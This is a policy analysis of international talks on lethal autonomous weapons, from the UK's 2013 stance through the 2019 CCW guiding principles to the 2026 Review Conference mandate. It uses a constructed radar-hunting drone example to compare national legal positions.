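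### The United Kingdom: a promise and a narrow definition

In May 2013 the United Kingdom told the UN Human Rights Council that international humanitarian law (IHL) was "sufficient to regulate the use" of autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, defended this position in Parliament the next month, saying that IHL "was designed to withstand future changes in technology" (Hansard, 2013). Nia Griffith, the Labour MP who had called the debate, had argued before he spoke that existing law never envisaged weapons making their own decisions to kill. She wanted a moratorium before investment made an arms race impossible to stop.

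Burt said that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all". He agreed with Griffith that robots would never meet the requirements of IHL, and concluded that the law should already prevent anyone from developing such weapons. But he also called the law a robust enough framework for regulating their development and use, and described British policy as more restrictive than the law. These statements are hard to reconcile. If IHL ruled the weapons out, a policy of not developing them would add no restriction. If IHL allowed some of them, Britain's restraint depended on a policy that a later government could change, and Burt expressly reserved the right to develop the technology as it evolved.

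The government also promised that British weapons would always operate under human control. When another MP asked about a naval weapon that works automatically once its crew has set it up, Burt answered that setting the parameters was the human element. By that standard, a weapon that picks its own targets can still count as being under human control.

Evans quotes British military doctrine from 2017, which reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Few, if any, weapons then under development could meet that test, so the government could rule out autonomous weapons and still build weapons that select and attack targets. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36 welcomed signs that the Ministry of Defence was becoming more flexible about the definition, probably under pressure from campaigners and a House of Lords committee.

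By 2020 Britain's position had more substance than its opposition to new law suggested. Moyes (2020), in *UK policy on autonomous weapons*, found useful detail on human control scattered through British statements, and some openness to a code of conduct. The Ministry of Defence (2021) wanted states to exchange good practice on the human role at every stage, from development to use. In Article 36's *Letter to the UK government*, campaigners worried that this approach might put too much weight on the early stages. Good design can prevent many mistakes, but designers cannot know who will be near a target when the weapon is used years later.

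The best British argument is that broad principles adapt to new technology better than detailed rules do. The United Kingdom's *Characterization of LAWS* still made this argument in 2023. It is a good reason to keep any new rule general, but it doesn't show that a general rule on human control would be unnecessary.

### Israel, Australia, South Korea and China

Human Rights Watch's 2020 survey found that Israel, Australia and South Korea also opposed a treaty or wanted to put one off. Israel asked states to keep an open mind because autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than soldiers. Australia expected the weapons to help avoid civilian casualties, and its foreign minister called a ban "premature" in March 2018. South Korea shared much of Austria's concern about weapons that remove meaningful human control, but it also thought negotiations were premature.

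China did not base its position on existing law being enough. In 2016 it said that autonomous weapons created considerable uncertainty about compliance with international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch was not surprised that China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, since China was among the countries most advanced in pursuing the technology. It also noted that by 2020 China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban on use.

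A ban on use would still make an attack with such weapons unlawful. But armies could have them ready when a war began, and each side would have to trust the other not to use them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons, and states went on stockpiling them for decades.

### A constructed example: hunting for radars

Suppose a commander launches a loitering weapon, a drone that circles until it detects a target and then dives into it. For two hours, the drone can attack any air-defence radar whose signals it recognises within a stretch of farmland 20 kilometres across. The commander doesn't know where the radars are or whether any will transmit.

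The United States considers that this attack can be lawful even though the targets are unknown at activation. The commander needs good evidence that the weapon picks out military radars and ignores civilian transmitters. The commander must also estimate how many civilians will be near possible targets during those two hours and take feasible precautions, which might include monitoring the flight and making the drone disarm itself when the time is up.

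Russia would probably not call the drone a lethal autonomous weapon, because its definition excludes ordnance. It would still apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) says that limits on targets, duration and area could make such weapons more predictable and help them comply with international humanitarian law. The paper lets each state decide what form control takes.

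The United Kingdom would require a weapon review, positive identification of the target as a military objective, and human authority over the decision to strike. The drone would fall outside the UK's 2017 definition because it follows a signal and does not understand the commander's intent. It is less clear whether the "decision to strike" is the launch or the dive. Setting the area and time may be enough if it is the launch, but somebody has to approve the target if it is the dive.

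Austria's proposed rule would require commanders to do much of what the United States already expects of them. They would have to understand what triggers the weapon, assess the area and set any limits needed to keep the effects foreseeable. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* calls for similar requirements, including that users understand what the weapon might mistake for a target.

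All four governments could therefore approve the same attack in empty farmland. But suppose that after ninety minutes, with the drone's link to its operator cut by jamming, an enemy crew parks its radar beside a block of flats and switches it on. The radar is still a military target and the drone has identified it correctly, but nobody can reconsider whether the expected civilian deaths have become excessive.

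In the American view, the commander's legal position depends on what was known at launch and which precautions were feasible. The plan may already have been unlawful if the move was foreseeable, but otherwise the commander may have complied with the law. Austria would ask whether the commander had kept enough control for the attack to remain acceptable if circumstances changed. Keeping that control might have required a shorter flight or a smaller area. Austria's rule would not settle whether two hours was too long, and governments would still disagree about some cases.

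The legal difference is clearest if the commander relied on good test results without understanding what else could trigger an attack, but the drone hit only radars and harmed no civilians. The United States recommends training and proper understanding as good practice, but on its reading the commander would break IHL only by failing to take due care to protect civilians. Under Austria's rule, launching the weapon without understanding it would itself be unlawful.

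## What did the 2019 guiding principles settle, and where did the dispute stand when Hajnoczi left office?

The guiding principles settled that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, which hardly anyone had contested. The principles left open how much control a person must keep over an attack, which Austria wanted a treaty to decide. When Hajnoczi retired in October 2020, the GGE was still discussing that question and had no mandate to negotiate.

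### How the August 2018 session ended

Governments put three main proposals to the GGE in August 2018. Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and France and Germany proposed a political declaration. Other states preferred to keep discussing how people and machines should work together and how existing law applied, and to share good practice on weapon reviews.

According to the United Nations report on the session, the declaration would have affirmed that human control in the use of force is necessary and that human accountability is important. It would also have covered transparency and the review of new technology. In 2019 some states suggested that a declaration could lead to a non-binding code of conduct, according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019).

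Governments could have adopted a declaration without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and some that refused a treaty might have joined. The drawback for Austria was that reluctant governments could have ignored the declaration and still argued that the CCW had dealt with the problem.

The United States and Russia refused to accept a negotiating mandate. Because the GGE adopted its report by consensus, their refusal kept out any recommendation to negotiate. Delegates agreed on the final text only after 1 a.m. on 1 September. It listed the competing proposals without choosing any of them. The talks continued in 2019, but the group met for only seven days, down from ten in 2018.

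The session produced ten statements under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles". States affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The GGE added an eleventh in 2019. CCW states endorsed all eleven at their annual meeting that November and annexed them to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) on the meeting.

### The eleven principles

Four of the principles deal with law and responsibility. Principle (a) affirms that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including any autonomous ones that states might develop. Under (b), people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, partly by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Principle (e) requires states to determine whether international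 law would forbid using any new weapon they study, develop or acquire.

Austria and the United States could both find their own arguments in the guiding principles. Austria's view that nobody can outsource legal obligations to machines is close to principle (b), but so is the American view that the law already places its duties on people. Principle (e) created no new duty, because it applies "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so the United States could accept it and still treat its own reviews as voluntary.

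The phrase "command and control" in principle (d) refers to military authority over forces, so a weapon could search for targets by itself for days and still operate within a responsible chain of command.

The one principle that states added in 2019, principle (c), deals with human-machine interaction. This interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. Its quality and extent depend on several factors, including the setting of the operation and what the weapon can do.

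States chose the word "interaction" after failing to agree on human control. In the 2019 talks, many delegations said meaningful human control was necessary for complying with IHL, but others doubted that the term was useful when people understood it so differently. They also disagreed about whether someone must supervise a weapon while it operates. Some pointed out that many existing weapons do not allow this, and that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. Using "interaction" let states avoid the argument because the word implies so little that even pressing a button by reflex would count.

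Austria gained an acknowledgement that the human role matters to whether an attack is lawful. But principle (c) makes compliance with existing law the only measure of how large that role must be, which was Estonia's view and close to the American one. Its reference to various stages also lets a government argue that careful programming and testing are enough.

Two principles concern risk. States should consider the physical and cyber security of the weapons, the danger that terrorists will acquire them and the danger of proliferation (f). They should also assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment (g). These are sensible precautions, but a government could consider the danger of proliferation and still export the weapon.

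The other four mostly concern how states should approach the subject. Under (h), states should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with IHL, which is the American argument that autonomy can protect civilians. Under (i), they should not treat the technology as if it were human, which both sides could agree with. They should also not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j). In (k), states affirmed that the CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the issue. A government that wanted to keep its veto over the talks could cite (k) against moving them to another forum, although "an appropriate framework" does not mean the only one.

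None of the eleven principles prohibits any weapon or any way of using one. They do not define autonomous weapons, require a commander to be able to predict an attack, limit an attack's duration and area, or set a special rule for weapons aimed at people. States went slightly further in one respect in the 2018 report. They noted that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation where this was feasible and necessary to comply with IHL, but they did not make this a principle.

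The principles would therefore change little for the commander whose drone hunts for radars over farmland for two hours. The commander would remain answerable for the attack, and the state should have assessed the drone's risks beforehand. But the principles did not specify whether two hours was too long, or whether somebody had to be able to call the drone back.

### Common ground or a substitute for rules?

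The campaign group Article 36 criticised the principles as too incomplete and unclear to be an adequate response to autonomous weapons. The text supports much of this criticism, since several principles are only requests for governments to consider a problem. The principles are in one way weaker than the Franco-German declaration, which also had no legal force but would have affirmed that human control is necessary.

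There is still a reasonable case for the guiding principles. Austria, Russia and the United States all accepted the text, and any government that did so would contradict its own stated position if it blamed a software error for a massacre and held nobody responsible. It would also find it hard to claim that a new weapon falls outside existing law. The principles also gave the GGE a way to organise its work. The chair arranged draft conclusions under them in May 2019, and the United States used them in 2020 to propose detailed practices on accountability, testing and weapon reviews.

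States disagreed about what kind of text they had endorsed. In its statement for the September 2020 session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States rejected the view that the principles were useful only for guiding the GGE and said that the 2019 endorsement was meant to begin giving CCW members "meaningful outcomes". The 2018 wording favours the narrower view, since states introduced the principles there as a guide to "the continued work of the Group". But the annual meeting's endorsement makes the American reading more plausible.

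The more the principles counted as a result in themselves, the less urgent a treaty would appear, which may explain why an opponent of a treaty wanted to give them more weight. The principles were useful as common ground, but states had agreed on them by leaving out the minimum level of control that Austria wanted to settle.

### The word "development"

Along with the principles, states agreed on what the GGE should do before the CCW's next Review Conference in 2021. The group was to examine the legal, technological and military aspects of autonomous weapons and use the results and the principles for the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of a "normative and operational framework".

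The GGE's August 2019 report still had "development" in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that at least one state has not accepted. States removed the brackets at the November meeting. The objection was probably that developing a framework could mean adding new rules, rather than just clarifying existing ones. According to the 2019 summary, some delegations considered current IHL sufficient for any challenge that autonomous weapons might raise, so they had good reason to resist a mandate that implied otherwise.

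The phrase "normative and operational framework" gave treaty supporters less than they might have hoped, because such a framework need not be law. In September 2020 the United States said it was not persuaded that a treaty was necessary, and in the same statement described the principles themselves as the best immediately available means of "clarifying and further developing the normative framework". A 2019 proposal to compile existing law and good practice would also have fitted the mandate without creating any obligation. It was modelled on the Montreux Document of 2008, which did the same for private military companies.

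The mandate also left the content of any rule undecided. According to the chair of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, states had discussed whether to require direct human control with specific exceptions, or meaningful human control with specific prohibitions. Requiring direct control would mean making an exception for missile defences that fire by themselves. Under the other approach, states would still have to agree on which weapons to prohibit. Either rule could be binding or voluntary, so agreeing on its content would not by itself have ended the dispute over a treaty.

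### The position in October 2020

The pandemic delayed the GGE's first meeting of 2020 until 21–25 September, a few weeks before Hajnoczi retired. A second meeting, planned for November, was postponed to 2021. The group therefore had little time to work under its new mandate while he was in office.

At the September session the United States argued that "form must follow function", meaning that states should work through the substance before deciding whether the result would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. Austria had argued almost the reverse in 2019, saying that only negotiations could clarify the open points.

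The American position that states should agree on substance before legal form is sensible in principle, since states can hardly judge whether a rule should be binding before they know what it would require. But the United States did not specify how much agreement on substance would be enough to start negotiating, and because decisions required consensus, any state could keep blocking negotiations by saying the substance was not ready. The United States also already preferred the guiding principles to a treaty. Austria had chosen its preferred form in advance too, though it was at least proposing a process with an intended end.

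Campaigners counted 30 states that wanted a ban in 2020, only four more than in April 2018, and fewer than ten that firmly opposed a treaty. The firm opponents were a small minority, but they included the United States and Russia. Most governments were in neither group. The two counts measure different things, since a government could want a binding treaty on human control without calling for a ban. The 30 also included China, which wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons.

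Austria had also planned to host an international meeting on autonomous weapons in Vienna in early 2021. It appears to have held the meeting online that September instead, nearly a year after Hajnoczi's retirement.

### From 2021 to the 2026 Review Conference

The 2021 Review Conference extended the talks without a negotiating mandate. In 2023 states asked the GGE only for "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. By May 2025 they had still not agreed on a negotiating mandate in any forum, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

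In 2019, PAX listed France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Belgium as not supporting a treaty. In September 2025, all five were among the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that considered the elements a basis for negotiations.

At the Review Conference of November 2026, Austria and six other states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. The United States wanted a non-binding text that states could update easily and apply at once, and argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and any reference to prohibitions and restrictions, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia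 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by the advocacy group Lex International.

Early on 21 November, states told the GGE to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and report in 2028. The report must recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

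The GGE can now draft a whole instrument, which is some progress since 2023, but any member can still block a recommendation to make it binding. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee decides by majority. On 29 October it voted 163 to five to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against.
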